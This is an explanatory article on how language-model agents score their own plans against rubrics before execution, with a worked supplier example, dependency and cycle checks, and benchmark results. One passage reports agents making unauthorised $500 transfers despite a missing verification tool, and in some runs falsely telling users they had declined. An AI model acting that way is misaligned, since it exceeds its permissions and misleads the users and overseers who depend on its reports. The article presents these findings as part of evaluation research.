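# Rubric-based self-evaluation of plans by language models

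## Plans, rubrics and gates

In rubric-based self-evaluation of plans, a language model writes out the steps for a task and scores them against a written list of criteria before any of them runs. The scores determine whether the plan goes ahead, goes back for revision or stops. Developers build this procedure into agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases, search engines and email. They do this to catch faults while rewriting the plan can still fix them. A fault found halfway through execution has already used up time and money, and may have had irreversible effects.

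Discovering a problem late can waste a lot of work, though how much depends on the task. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect models to tools on a single software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), against 81,510 for the median completed run. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, and marked the step at which each run went wrong. An early mistake can spread through the later reasoning and still end in a fluent answer. But checking the plan could not have prevented all of these failures. In 45.9% of the runs, the decisive error came in the final third, and the most common cause was mismanagement of candidate answers, which happens during the search.

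The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three points at which an agent's work can be checked. A system can check the plan before execution, which requires a complete plan but allows it to be rejected before any irreversible effect. It can check each action just before it runs, which suits agents that plan as they go but leaves later steps unexamined. It can also analyse the record after the task is over, which is too late to prevent harm. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan before they act, recommends checking the plan first, particularly where a wrong plan would be hard or impossible to reverse.

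### What a plan contains

Classical planning defines a plan strictly. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. A planning problem consists of a set of possible states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, a starting state and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that leads from the starting state s₀ to a goal state sₙ, with sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step. An action's precondition is what must be true before it can run, and its effect is what it makes true. A sequence works when every precondition holds at the time its action runs and the effects together achieve the goal.

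Developers of agents use the word "plan" more loosely, for any list of steps written before execution, whether or not it would work. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) studies plans for answering business questions about a company's customer calls. It writes each step k as a triple (tₖ, pₖ, Dₖ), where tₖ is a tool, pₖ is an instruction for that tool, and Dₖ is the set of earlier steps that must finish first. The tool serves as the step type, a label from a fixed list that determines which tool or worker carries out the step. Each member of Dₖ is a dependency, a declared link that makes one step wait for another, usually because it uses the other's output. Since Dₖ may contain only numbers below k, no step can wait for itself, either directly or through other steps. Steps that do not wait for each other can run at the same time. The triple has no field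 for preconditions or effects, so a reader has to infer them from the instruction.

Suppose an agent's task is to email managers last quarter's late-delivery rates for suppliers A and B, with customers' main complaint about each. It may use five step types: QUERY reads a database, SEARCH looks through free text, COMPUTE calculates, WRITE drafts text and SEND sends it. The model knows that the complaints exist only in customers' emails. It produces this plan:

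| Step | Type | Description | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QUERY | Fetch last quarter's deliveries for suppliers A and B | nothing |
| 2 | COMPUTE | Calculate each supplier's late-delivery rate | 1 |
| 3 | QUERY | Find customers' main complaint about each supplier | nothing |
| 4 | WRITE | Write the comparison from the rates and the complaints | 2 |
| 5 | SEND | Email the comparison to the managers | 4 |

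The plan has three faults:

- Step 3 has the wrong type. The complaints are in emails, which are free text, so the step should be a SEARCH. A database worker would come back with nothing, or with something else.
- Step 4 lacks its dependency on step 3. A system that starts each step as soon as its declared dependencies finish could begin writing before the complaints arrive, or never pass them to the writer at all.
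- The delivery table holds no arrival dates, so step 2 cannot be done. Its precondition is a promised date and an actual date for every delivery. Step 1 supplies only what the table holds.

Anyone who knows the task can find the wrong type and the missing dependency by reading the plan, but not the missing dates.

### The rubric and its verdicts

The planner is the model that writes the plan, and the judge is the model that scores it. They can be different models, as in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), where one model criticises another's action plans. In self-evaluation the same model fills both roles and may overrate its own work. A checker is an ordinary program that tests some property of the plan by fixed rules.

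A rubric is the written standard that the judge applies. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as a structured set of explicit criteria, divided into independent units that an evaluator can verify one at a time. They also sort rubrics by grain. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. A rubric for the supplier plan could combine the analytic and atomic forms, with three dimensions and two yes-or-no criteria in each. A judge might answer it like this:

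| Dimension | Criterion | Verdict | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | Would the steps together produce what the task requires? | Yes | The plan obtains rates and complaints, compares them and sends the result |
| Logical coherence | Does each step make sense given the steps before it? | Yes | Late rates can come from the delivery records in step 1 |
| Dependency validity | Does every dependency point to an earlier step? | Yes | Steps 1, 2 and 4 all precede the steps that wait for them |
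| Dependency validity | Does each step declare every step whose output it uses? | No | Step 4 uses the complaints from step 3 but declares only step 2 |
| Type classification | Is every type on the allowed list? | Yes | All five steps use listed types |
| Type classification | Does each type suit the work described? | No | Step 3 needs SEARCH, because the complaints are in emails |

The judge caught the wrong type and the missing dependency, but not the lack of arrival dates in the delivery records. In the second row, it assumed the records include these dates, which is reasonable because delivery records usually do, but false here. If the planner relabels step 3 and adds the missing dependency, a second round of judging returns six yeses. Execution then stops at step 2, unless the COMPUTE worker substitutes another date, in which case the managers receive a wrong figure.

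Some evidence supports scoring dimensions separately. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a suite of specialised judges. One rated plan quality (among other things, whether the plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable subtasks), another rated tool selection (whether each subtask gets the most suitable tool), and another rated logical consistency (whether each step follows from earlier ones). On one set of agent runs, the suite identified 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single judge with one general prompt identified at most 154. Errors in completed runs often leave visible consequences, so these figures may not carry over to plans that have not yet been run.

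### The gate and its two errors

A gate is the rule that turns verdicts into a decision to accept, revise or stop. (*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses "gate" to mean a checker instead.) Some gates compare a total score with a threshold. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) uses a simpler gate. Before execution starts, its plan critic receives the task, the list of tools and the plan, and answers APPROVED or NEEDS_REVISION. It is instructed to approve any plausibly executable plan, and to demand revision only for a specific defect that a different plan would fix.

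That default sets the balance between false accepts, where a faulty plan passes, and false rejects, where a sound plan is sent back. A critic that approves when in doubt will make more false accepts and fewer false rejects than one that rejects when in doubt. In the supplier task, a false reject leads to another round of planning, while a false accept can give managers a wrong number.

Checkers also make both errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands covering 482 tools. It falsely accepted 4.2% of the invalid commands and falsely rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false reject came from the rule that compares a command's options with the tool's help text, which is sometimes incomplete. The rules on syntax and on the program itself caught half of all the errors with no false rejects.

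### Well formed, sensible, workable

Calling a plan "good" can mean that it is well formed, that it is sensible as written, or that it will work in the world. The supplier plan fares differently on each.

A plan is well formed if it obeys the rules of its format. Nathan and colleagues test this with a short program that checks the numbering of the dependencies and rejects any plan containing a cycle. The supplier plan would pass despite its faults, because its types are on the list and its dependencies point to earlier steps. A plan can omit a dependency or use the wrong type from the list without breaking a format rule.

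A plan is sensible as written if its steps suit their types, fit together, and would reach the goal if each worked as described. Deciding this takes some understanding of the task, which is why a judge is needed. Nathan and colleagues, for one of their dimensions, instruct the judge to assume that every instruction runs perfectly and then decide whether the final output would answer the original question. Afoud and Wu ask their plan judge nearly the same question. This is a fair way to isolate the logic of a plan, but a judge that assumes step 2 produces late rates cannot detect that the arrival dates are missing.

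Whether a plan is workable depends on facts outside its text, such as which columns a table has or what a search will return. Nathan and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not measure bad database queries or lookups that match no rows. How many of these problems a judge can catch depends on what it is shown. If it had the column names of the delivery table, it could catch the missing dates by reading, but it still could not detect whether the columns were empty.

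*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of agents' plans with the agents' success on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. A judge saw only the goal, the tools and the plan, and rated from 0 to 3 how good a strategy the plan was when written. Across two models and five ways of planning, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task never exceeded 0.181 in either direction. With DeepSeek-V4, plans for an executor that revises as it goes averaged 2.84, and the agent completed 64% of tasks. Plans for a method that executes several candidates and keeps the best result averaged 2.53, but the agent completed 91%. The extra attempts explain part of that difference, and ratings clustered near the top of the scale leave little room for correlation. Still, a gate based on these ratings would have been almost useless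 for predicting which tasks an agent would complete.

Better plans help when the difference in quality is large. Nathan and colleagues compared answers to 200 questions. Answers built on plans that people had written or corrected had a win rate of 58.7%, compared with 42.75% for answers produced without a plan and 33.33% for answers built on models' plans. The human-annotated plans also scored higher than the models' plans, which suggests that a plan's score gives some information about results. However, using a model's plan led to worse results than using no plan.

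Judges can confuse whether a plan is sound with whether it is workable, even when their instructions separate the two. In a small pilot by Afoud and Wu, one small language model wrote plans for factual questions that take several lookups, then judged those plans assuming every step would succeed. It rejected all five, repeatedly objecting that the plan did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another. That objection is about workability, and the model would have rejected a sound plan too, because no plan can guarantee what a lookup will return. The rejections may have done no harm, since only one of the pilot's 12 runs that followed a plan produced a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan.

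A single score makes the confusion harder to spot. Nathan and colleagues add up seven dimensions to a total of 100, with 20 points for matching tools to instructions and 10 for dependencies, and the judge deducts points for each faulty step. The five-step supplier plan, with one wrong tool and one wrong list of dependencies, would lose 4 points for the tool and 2 for the dependencies. It would score 94 if the judge found no other faults, and the total would not reflect the missing arrival dates.

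The information a judge is given also limits which faults it can find. In one of their worked examples, the question concerned refund-related calls longer than 30 minutes, but the plan's first step fetched interactions of every kind, including chats and emails. The model that examined the plan step by step did not see the question and marked this step as needing no change. Later rounds of criticism and revision improved other parts of the plan, but the first step still fetched the wrong records until human annotators reviewed and corrected the plan.

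## Checking logical coherence

If a judge is asked only whether a plan is coherent, it can answer yes because the steps read well, without checking how any two of them relate. Narrower questions make it check those relations. The table below splits coherence into four such questions and gives the answers for the supplier plan, assuming step 3 already has the type SEARCH and step 4 already waits for step 3.

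| Question | What the judge needs | Supplier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Do any steps contradict each other or the task? | The task and the plan | No |
| Does every step contribute to the result? | The task and the plan | Yes, each step feeds a later one or sends the email |
| Do the steps together suffice for the goal? | The task, the plan and the assumption that every step succeeds | Yes |
| Does the plan rest on an unstated premise? | The text to find the premise, outside facts to test it | Yes, that the delivery records include arrival dates |

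A careful reader can find contradictions and steps that contribute nothing from the plan's text alone. For example, the reader could object if step 1 fetched this quarter's deliveries when the task concerned last quarter's. Reading can determine whether the steps are sufficient only under the assumption in the table, and it can reveal an unstated premise but not test it.

### Tracking the state

Planning researchers have a standard procedure that covers most of these questions:

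1. Write down the facts that hold at the start.
2. List the next step's preconditions and look for each one among the facts. If one is missing, the plan fails at this step.
3. Add the facts that the step makes true and strike out those it makes false.
4. After the last step, compare the remaining facts with the goal.

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) gives an example with toy blocks. Block b is on block c, and block a is on the table. The goal is a tower with b at the bottom, c in the middle and a on top. A language model's plan begins by lifting a off c. That action requires a to be on c, but a is on the table, so the plan fails at its first step.

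The researchers then swapped the names a and b throughout the plan, which made every action possible. The plan now lifts b off c, puts b down, stacks c on b, lifts c off again, sets c on the table and stacks a on c. It still fails, because c ends up on the table instead of on b. Deleting the two actions that take c off b and put it down leaves a plan that works. Because both actions were possible, only a comparison with the goal would have exposed them as harmful.

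The rules of the blocks game define every precondition. For an agent's plan the judge has to infer them, and it cannot find a precondition missing if it never thought to list it. For the supplier plan, a thorough judge might produce this:

| Step | Must be true beforehand | Source | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch deliveries | The database holds last quarter's deliveries | Implied by the task | The agent has the records |
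| 2. Calculate late rates | Every record has a promised date and an arrival date | None | The agent has both rates |
| 3. Find main complaints | The agent can search customers' emails | Known at the start | The agent has the complaints |
| 4. Write the comparison | The agent has the rates and the complaints | Steps 2 and 3 | The text is ready |
| 5. Email the managers | The text is ready and the agent has the managers' addresses | Step 4 for the text, none for the addresses | The managers have the comparison |

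If one judge assumes that delivery records include arrival dates, it writes "step 1" as the source for step 2, and the plan passes because the end state matches the goal. Another judge, required to identify where the arrival dates come from, finds no source and fails the plan at step 2. Both judges use the same text and procedure, and differ only in which facts they accept at the start.

A judge that fails every unsupported premise will reject many sound plans, much as the small model in Afoud and Wu's pilot rejected all five of its own. Step 5, for example, needs the managers' addresses, which the task doesn't supply either, but the email tool probably has an address book. It makes more sense to treat an unsupported premise as an open question. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) separates three responses to such a gap: ask the user what they meant, request the missing data or permission,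 or decline because the environment cannot support the task. For the supplier plan, the natural response is to request the delivery table's column names.

### How well models do the tracking

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open-weight models on 1,040 questions about formal planning problems, 130 for each of eight tasks. A program graded the answers. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning in writing before it answered, was right on 93.1% of the questions about validating a plan and 76.2% of those about the state after an action. It was right on only 39.2% of the questions about which actions are possible in a given state, and its wrong answers were often incomplete lists of actions.

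A judge usually has to check only whether one particular action is possible, which is much easier than listing every possible action. Average accuracy on this topic was 15.5% for free-form answers and 66 percentage points higher for yes-or-no questions, although lucky guesses account for part of the gain.

Accuracy on state updates and plan validation rose with model size and with written reasoning, but accuracy on identifying reachable states hardly improved with either. Qwen3.5-27B answered just 56.9% of the questions about reachable states correctly. This suggests that a model acting as a judge will be better at checking a given plan, which only requires following it from state to state, than at establishing that no plan could succeed, which requires reasoning about every state that any plan might reach.

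However, a model that follows a plan can still reach a wrong verdict. Huang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5 models of several sizes to judge whether candidate answers were valid. The models were right half the time. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the activations contained information that the verdicts did not reflect.

Writing out the state does not always help either. *ProRAC* (2025) has a language model update the state after each action before it answers. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accuracy in judging whether actions were possible rose in four of six test domains and never fell. Accuracy in validating whole plans rose in two domains, stayed level in one and fell in three, in one case from 90% to 30%. The scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests very few questions per domain, so the individual drops may be noise. Even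 so, a model can judge individual steps correctly and still misjudge the whole plan.

### Logic errors in agents' plans

Formal problems are tidier than the requests agents receive. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 areas of use, such as budgeting, travel and market research. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan before anything runs. In 900, it sees a partly completed task and predicts the next one to three actions. The remaining cases include irrelevant tools (1,500), a broken tool that the agent needs (300) or an unsolvable task (400).

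The judge for whole plans was Gemini 3 Pro, which saw a validated reference plan alongside the one it was judging. It decided whether the plan was correct, graded how serious its faults were, and marked any of six errors:

- **Goal understanding:** the plan misreads what the user wants.
- **Incompleteness:** it leaves out part of the task. When the model is predicting next actions, this category covers stopping too early.
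- **Constraint violation:** it breaks an explicit condition in the task or the instructions.
- **Logic error:** a step lacks a prerequisite, comes in an impossible order, depends on something that cannot supply what it needs, or forms part of a circle.
- **Tool use:** it misunderstands what a tool does.
- **Hallucination:** it relies on invented facts, tools or results.

A plan that differs from the reference does not contain a logic error if it would still work. The six categories do not correspond one-to-one with the four questions about coherence. Contradicting the task counts as a constraint violation, and falling short of the goal counts as incompleteness. No category covers a step whose only fault is that it contributes nothing.

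One of GPT-5's plans contains a logic error. A user wanted to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, with extra cars if the number did not divide equally. The plan correctly calculated how many extra cars to buy but left them out of the later calculations. Each step is reasonable when read alone, but a judge could find the error from the text by checking whether later steps use each step's result.

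The next table gives the share of whole plans with a logic error, and then how often five of the models refused unsolvable tasks.

| Model | Plans with a logic error | Refused: contradictory constraints | Refused: missing information | Refused: tool removed | Refused: image missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9% | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
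| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2% | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

Logic errors were far rarer in the 2025 models than in GPT-4o, but all 12 models violated constraints more often than they made logic errors. GPT-5 violated constraints in 16.4% of its whole plans, which is a good reason to give the task's constraints a separate criterion.

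The low rates also exclude the kind of fault that makes the supplier plan fail, because under the standard instructions for writing whole plans, the model had to assume that every tool works perfectly and that the tools can fully solve the query.

The strictness of the judge's instructions also affects how many errors it finds. The judge found logic errors in 16.3% of GPT-5's next-action predictions, more than twice the rate for whole plans, but for next actions it was told to count even a potential risk as an error. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with human verdicts fell from 92.2% to 80.8% without a reference plan, which an agent's gate normally doesn't have.

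### Noticing that a plan cannot work

Sun and colleagues made the unsolvable cases by altering 100 solvable tasks in four ways. In the "contradictory constraints" cases, the altered query typically requires a particular tool or data source and states that it is out of service, rather than making two conflicting demands. One such query asks the agent to classify planets using a server that is offline. In the "missing information" cases, the query refers to something the agent has never seen, such as an email address the user mentioned in a phone call.

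So in both groups, the wording of the query reveals the problem. Even so, GPT-5 refused only 40% of the tasks with missing information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19%. The failures the researchers describe include plans with placeholders for the missing facts. Nothing in the supplier task indicates that the arrival dates are missing, so a planner would presumably notice that gap even less often.

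GPT-4o made nearly six times as many logic errors as GPT-5 but refused almost the same share of tasks with contradictory constraints and of tasks with missing information. Being better at writing coherent steps evidently does not make a model much more likely to question the assumptions behind them, so a rubric should score the two separately.

These refusal rates describe planners. A judge has a finished plan and a direct question to answer, which may help it find a gap that the planner missed, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19% doesn't estimate how often the same model would catch missing information as a judge. But since the model declined to plan only 19% of the tasks with missing information, plans for up to 81% of them could reach a judge used as a gate. In self-evaluation, the judge also has the same knowledge as the planner that missed the problem, and the plan it reads treats the missing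 item as if it were available.

Newer models do better on some of these problems, though not reliably. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is feasible and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. A model gets credit only if it acts on the first and declines or asks for clarification on the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%, only a little higher than GPT-5 at 49.6%.

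Here the models did worse when constraints conflicted than when something was missing. On average, they got 33% of the pairs with conflicting constraints right, and 67% of the pairs where the agent lacked a suitable tool. GPT-5.5 scored 40.6% on conflicting constraints and 60.5% on a missing parameter. GPT-5 had refused 80% of the "contradictory" tasks in the Agent Planning Benchmark, but here it declined only 48.1% of the conflicting tasks whose feasible twin it had completed.

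The two benchmarks probably use the same word for different things. Two demands that cannot both be met are harder to spot than a notice that a required server is offline, because the model has to compare the demands and work out the consequence. The Agent Planning Benchmark alone therefore does not show that a judge can reliably detect contradictions.

Agents also tend to continue when a task is logically impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents recognised the problem in 32 of 360 attempts at formally unsolvable tasks. They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Their claims of impossibility were therefore credible, but the lack of such a claim was very little evidence that a task could be solved. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) likewise found that agents frequently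 continued without a capability that the task required.

When agents acted step by step and missed that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten attempts ended with an action whose precondition did not hold. To find the flaw in such a plan, a judge would only need to track the state up to the first unmet precondition, without proving that the task is impossible. Tracking the state was the easier of the two in Huang and colleagues' results.

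### Why fluent prose can pass for coherence

A plan step can name a result without saying how to get it. "Calculate each supplier's late-delivery rate" sounds complete even if no earlier step obtains the delivery dates, because the reader assumes they are available. Similarly, a judge reading for sense may see "then" or "using these results" and assume that two steps are connected without checking whether they are.

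The instructions for judging next actions in the Agent Planning Benchmark include an example of a step described as extracting the last four digits of some account numbers. The step's tool call already contains the digits, though no earlier step produced them. The judge must mark this as a logic error, even if the description sounds sensible.

Liu and colleagues found that agents' actions sometimes contradicted their statements while they were running. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised $500 transfers. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the forbidden action and told the user that they had declined. A judge could miss a similar contradiction in a plan if it gives credit for a written caution without checking that some step acts on it.

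A plan can also look plausible well past the point where it can no longer be executed. In experiments by Armony and colleagues, the models' plans were executable on average only up to action 2.65, in problems where a conventional planning program needed 8.4 actions. The remaining actions may be familiar and in a plausible order, but they start from a state that the agent never reaches.

This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared verdicts on the same faulty plan written in plain and in polished language. How much fluency raises a coherence score is therefore unknown. Still, the judge can guard against any such effect with little extra work by listing each step's inputs and outputs before giving a verdict. For step 2 of the supplier plan, the inputs are promised dates and arrival dates, and the output is late rates. The judge then has to find a source for the arrival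 dates or leave that source blank.

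## Checking dependencies

A judge that has listed each step's inputs and outputs can find the dependencies, which are the inputs that other steps produce. Drawing each dependency as an arrow from the step that produces the input to the step that uses it turns the plan into a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. In the supplier plan, the declared links run from step 1 to step 2, from 2 to 4, and from 4 to 5, but the link from 3 to 4 is missing.

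The executor, the program that runs the plan, uses these links to determine when to start each step and what data to give it. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the executor LLMCompiler, which fills in each tool call's arguments from completed outputs and releases the call once it is ready. A faulty link can therefore cause a step to start at the wrong time, receive the wrong data, or both.

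| Fault | Example in the supplier plan | Effect at execution |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a step that does not exist | Step 4 waits for step 6 | A crash when the executor looks up step 6, or an endless wait |
| Cycle | Step 2 waits for step 4, which waits for step 2 | Deadlock: neither step ever starts |
| Missing link | Step 4 does not wait for step 3 | Step 4 runs without the complaints |
| Needless link | Step 3 waits for step 2 | The right result, but later |
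| Right order, wrong data | Step 4 waits for step 2 but reads supplier A's late rate as supplier B's | A wrong answer with no error message |

Suppose the five steps take 5, 1, 20, 10 and 1 seconds. If every link is correct, the search for complaints runs alongside the first two steps, the writing starts at second 20 and the email goes out at second 31. If the link from step 3 to step 4 is missing, the writing starts at second 6 and the email goes out to the managers at second 17, three seconds before the search finishes. If step 3 needlessly waits for step 2, the email is correct but goes out at second 37.

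A missing dependency can go unnoticed for a long time. An executor that runs the steps one by one and passes all earlier results to each step would still complete the supplier plan with the complaints included. The fault would appear only when a developer switched to parallel execution.

Needless links are usually the least harmful fault. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much time parallel execution saves. They timed each step of an agent that worked through its tasks in sequence, then found the longest path through each plan's graph, which sets the shortest possible running time. By this estimate, parallel execution would cut the average time by between a fifth and a third. That saving is lost if needless links join all of a plan's steps into a single chain. Some extra links add no time. For instance, step 5 could also wait for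 step 2 without delay, because it already waits for step 4, which starts later.

### Testing for cycles

A checker should first confirm that every declared dependency names an existing step. It can then test for cycles as follows:

1. For each step, count the dependencies it declares.
2. Remove a step whose count is zero, and subtract one from the count of every step that waits for it.
3. Repeat until no remaining step has a count of zero.
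4. If no steps remain, the plan has no cycle. If some remain, it has at least one.

The table shows the test on the supplier plan and on a version in which step 2 also depends on step 4. Each row gives the counts for steps 1 to 5 in order, with a dash for each step the test has removed.

| Supplier plan | Counts | Version with a cycle | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | Start | 0, 2, 0, 1, 1 |
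| Remove step 1 | –, 0, 0, 1, 1 | Remove step 1 | –, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Remove step 2 | –, –, 0, 0, 1 | Remove step 3 | –, 1, –, 1, 1 |
| Remove step 3 | –, –, –, 0, 1 | No count is zero | Steps 2, 4 and 5 remain |
| Remove step 4 | –, –, –, –, 0 | | |
| Remove step 5 | No steps remain | | |

The test never misses a cycle, because each step in a cycle depends on another step in it, so none of their counts can be the first to reach zero. It also never reports a cycle that isn't there. If steps remain and none has a count of zero, each one depends on another remaining step. Since the plan has a finite number of steps, following these dependencies backwards must eventually lead to a step already visited, which completes a cycle. In the example, starting at step 5 leads to 4, then 2, then 4 again. Step 5 is not part of the cycle and remains only because it depends on step 4.

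The test removes each step at most once and subtracts at most once for each link, so its running time for a plan with *n* steps and *m* links is proportional to *n* + *m*, provided the program keeps a list of the steps whose count is zero. A 15-step plan without a cycle can have at most 105 links, so the test takes negligible time compared with a call to a language model.

The order of removal, called a topological sort, is also an order in which the steps can run. Qiao and colleagues used it to clean their data, in which GPT-4 had numbered the steps of each task and then drawn the links between them. They sorted each graph, always removing the lowest-numbered available step first, and discarded any task whose sorted order differed from the numbering, which happens when a link runs from a later step to an earlier one. This check eliminated 29.8% of the data. So a model from 2024 can write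 steps in a sensible order and then draw links that contradict it.

### Finding a missing link

Leaving out a link never creates a cycle, so the cycle test cannot detect missing links and passes even a plan with no links.

When the test removes step 3 from the supplier plan, no other count changes, because no step is listed as depending on it. This is a clue that a link is missing, so a checker could flag every step that has no successor and does not deliver something to the user. *CHATDIFY* (Fan and Ma, 2026) includes a related check, for unreachable steps, in a system that builds workflows for the Dify application platform. But flagging steps without successors would not catch the missing link if any other step used the complaints. For example, if the plan also saved them to a file, step 3 would have a successor even though step 4 still lacked its link.

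The graph's general shape helps even less. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) used four summary measures of a run's dependencies, such as the number of links per step and the length of the longest chain, to predict which agent runs had failed. Zhao then rewired the links so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. The true links did not predict failure significantly better than the rewired ones in any of six collections of runs. The rewiring cannot change two of the four measures, which limits what the test could detect. Still, the result gives no reason for a gate to favour plans with many links or long chains.

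A checker can find a missing dependency if the plan marks where each step uses another's output. In the format of Nathan and colleagues, a step refers to an earlier result by its number in brackets. One of their sample plans ends with a step that compares the scores from "(4)" with those from "(5)" and lists 4 and 5 as its dependencies. If step 4 of the supplier plan read "Write the comparison from (2) and (3)" but declared only step 2, a program could find the fault by comparing the bracketed numbers with the declared dependencies. The format would need a notation reserved for references, because otherwise the program could mistake "the top (3) complaints" for a reference to step 3 and reject a valid plan.

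Named inputs and outputs allow a more thorough check. The supplier plan might declare these:

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | supplier_names, quarter | deliveries |
| 2 | deliveries | late_rates |
| 3 | supplier_names | complaints |
| 4 | late_rates, complaints | comparison |
| 5 | comparison, manager_addresses | sent_email |

For each input, the checker looks up the step that produces it and follows the declared links to see whether that step comes earlier. Step 3 produces *complaints*, but no path leads from step 3 to step 4, so the checker rejects the plan. It also flags *manager_addresses*, which no step produces, unless a developer has listed the addresses as available from the start.

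Fan and Ma's system applies this rule to single fields. A reference in a workflow names a step and one field of its output, and the checker confirms that an earlier step defines the field and that its data type suits the step that reads it. References this specific could also reveal the supplier plan's hidden fault. Step 2 would have to cite an arrival date from step 1, and a checker that knew the delivery table's columns would find no such field. The name *deliveries* is too general to show that the date is missing. A type check would still miss some wrong references, such as a swap of supplier A's late rate with supplier B's, because both are numbers.

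Fan and Ma used 100 tasks to measure what their static checks, which do not run the workflow, add to the system. They also tested the system with and without trial runs, in which the workflow runs on sample inputs and a model judges the result.

| Model | Neither | Static checks only | Trial runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.7 | 71% | 73% | 93% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 71% | 83% | 91% |
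| DeepSeek-v4 | 33% | 44% | 67% | 75% |

Static checks helped more when there were no trial runs to catch the same faults later, at least for the two weaker models. With GLM-5.1, removing the checks from the full system raised token use from 348,000 to 426,000 per task. These figures reflect checks for missing fields and out-of-range values as well as faulty links. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because to count as a success, a workflow had to pass the static check itself and get approval from the same model that built it.

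The original supplier plan doesn't declare names or cite numbers. Step 4 refers only to "the rates and the complaints". A program could match "complaints" to the word "complaint" in step 3, but the match would fail if step 4 mentioned "customer feedback" instead. A person or a judge would have to read for meaning to recognise that dependency.

The judge then needs a question that it can't answer just from the order of the steps. The scoring instructions in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark for plans in the physical world, allow at most a quarter of the marks for an explanation based only on sequence or general convenience. A full explanation has to identify the condition that the earlier step creates and the later one requires. For the supplier plan, "step 4 comes after step 3" would earn little, while "step 4 quotes the complaints that step 3 finds" would identify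 the link.

A plan with declarations still needs judgment, because the planner writes the declarations too. If it omits *complaints* from the inputs to step 4, the remaining names and links are still consistent, so the checker passes the plan. A judge can compare the declared inputs with the step's description, which is a narrower task than finding every dependency in free text.

The reverse check, looking for declared links that carry no data, can expose unnecessary links, but a link may exist only to enforce an order. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes resource dependencies, where one tool's output fits another's input, from temporal dependencies, where one tool has to follow another. If a manager had to approve the comparison before it was emailed, the email step would have to wait for the approval even if it used none of the approval's text. A checker that deleted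 every link without data would allow the email to be sent before the manager approved it.

### When something undoes an earlier step

A plan can have all the links its data requires and still fail because another step destroys what a link is supposed to deliver. Classical planning covers this case with a stricter definition of dependency. Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CaT-BENCH*, start from the usual idea that step *i* must precede step *j* if an effect of *i* satisfies a precondition of *j*. They add the case where *j* builds on or changes what *i* made. For the first kind, three conditions guarantee that a fact *p* is available when *j* needs it:

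- *p* is an effect of *i* and a precondition of *j*.
- The links force *i* to run before *j*.
- No step that could run between them makes *p* false.

Planning researchers call such a connection a causal link and call a step that could break it a threat. In a plan with parallel steps, a step counts as "between" two others if any order permitted by the links puts it there, regardless of how the steps are numbered.

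Suppose steps 1 and 3 of the supplier plan both save their results in a temporary table called *results*. Step 2 correctly waits for step 1, but if step 3 overwrites the table before step 2 reads it, step 2 will try to calculate late rates from complaints. This fault can occur even though the plan has no cycle and no missing data link. The planner can fix it by giving the tables different names or by making step 3 wait until step 2 has finished.

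A checker finds such threats by taking each causal link and examining every other step that the links allow to run between the two steps it connects. This requires a list of what each step destroys as well as what it creates, which agents' plans rarely include. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a formal check of preconditions that assumes each model step meets its specification.

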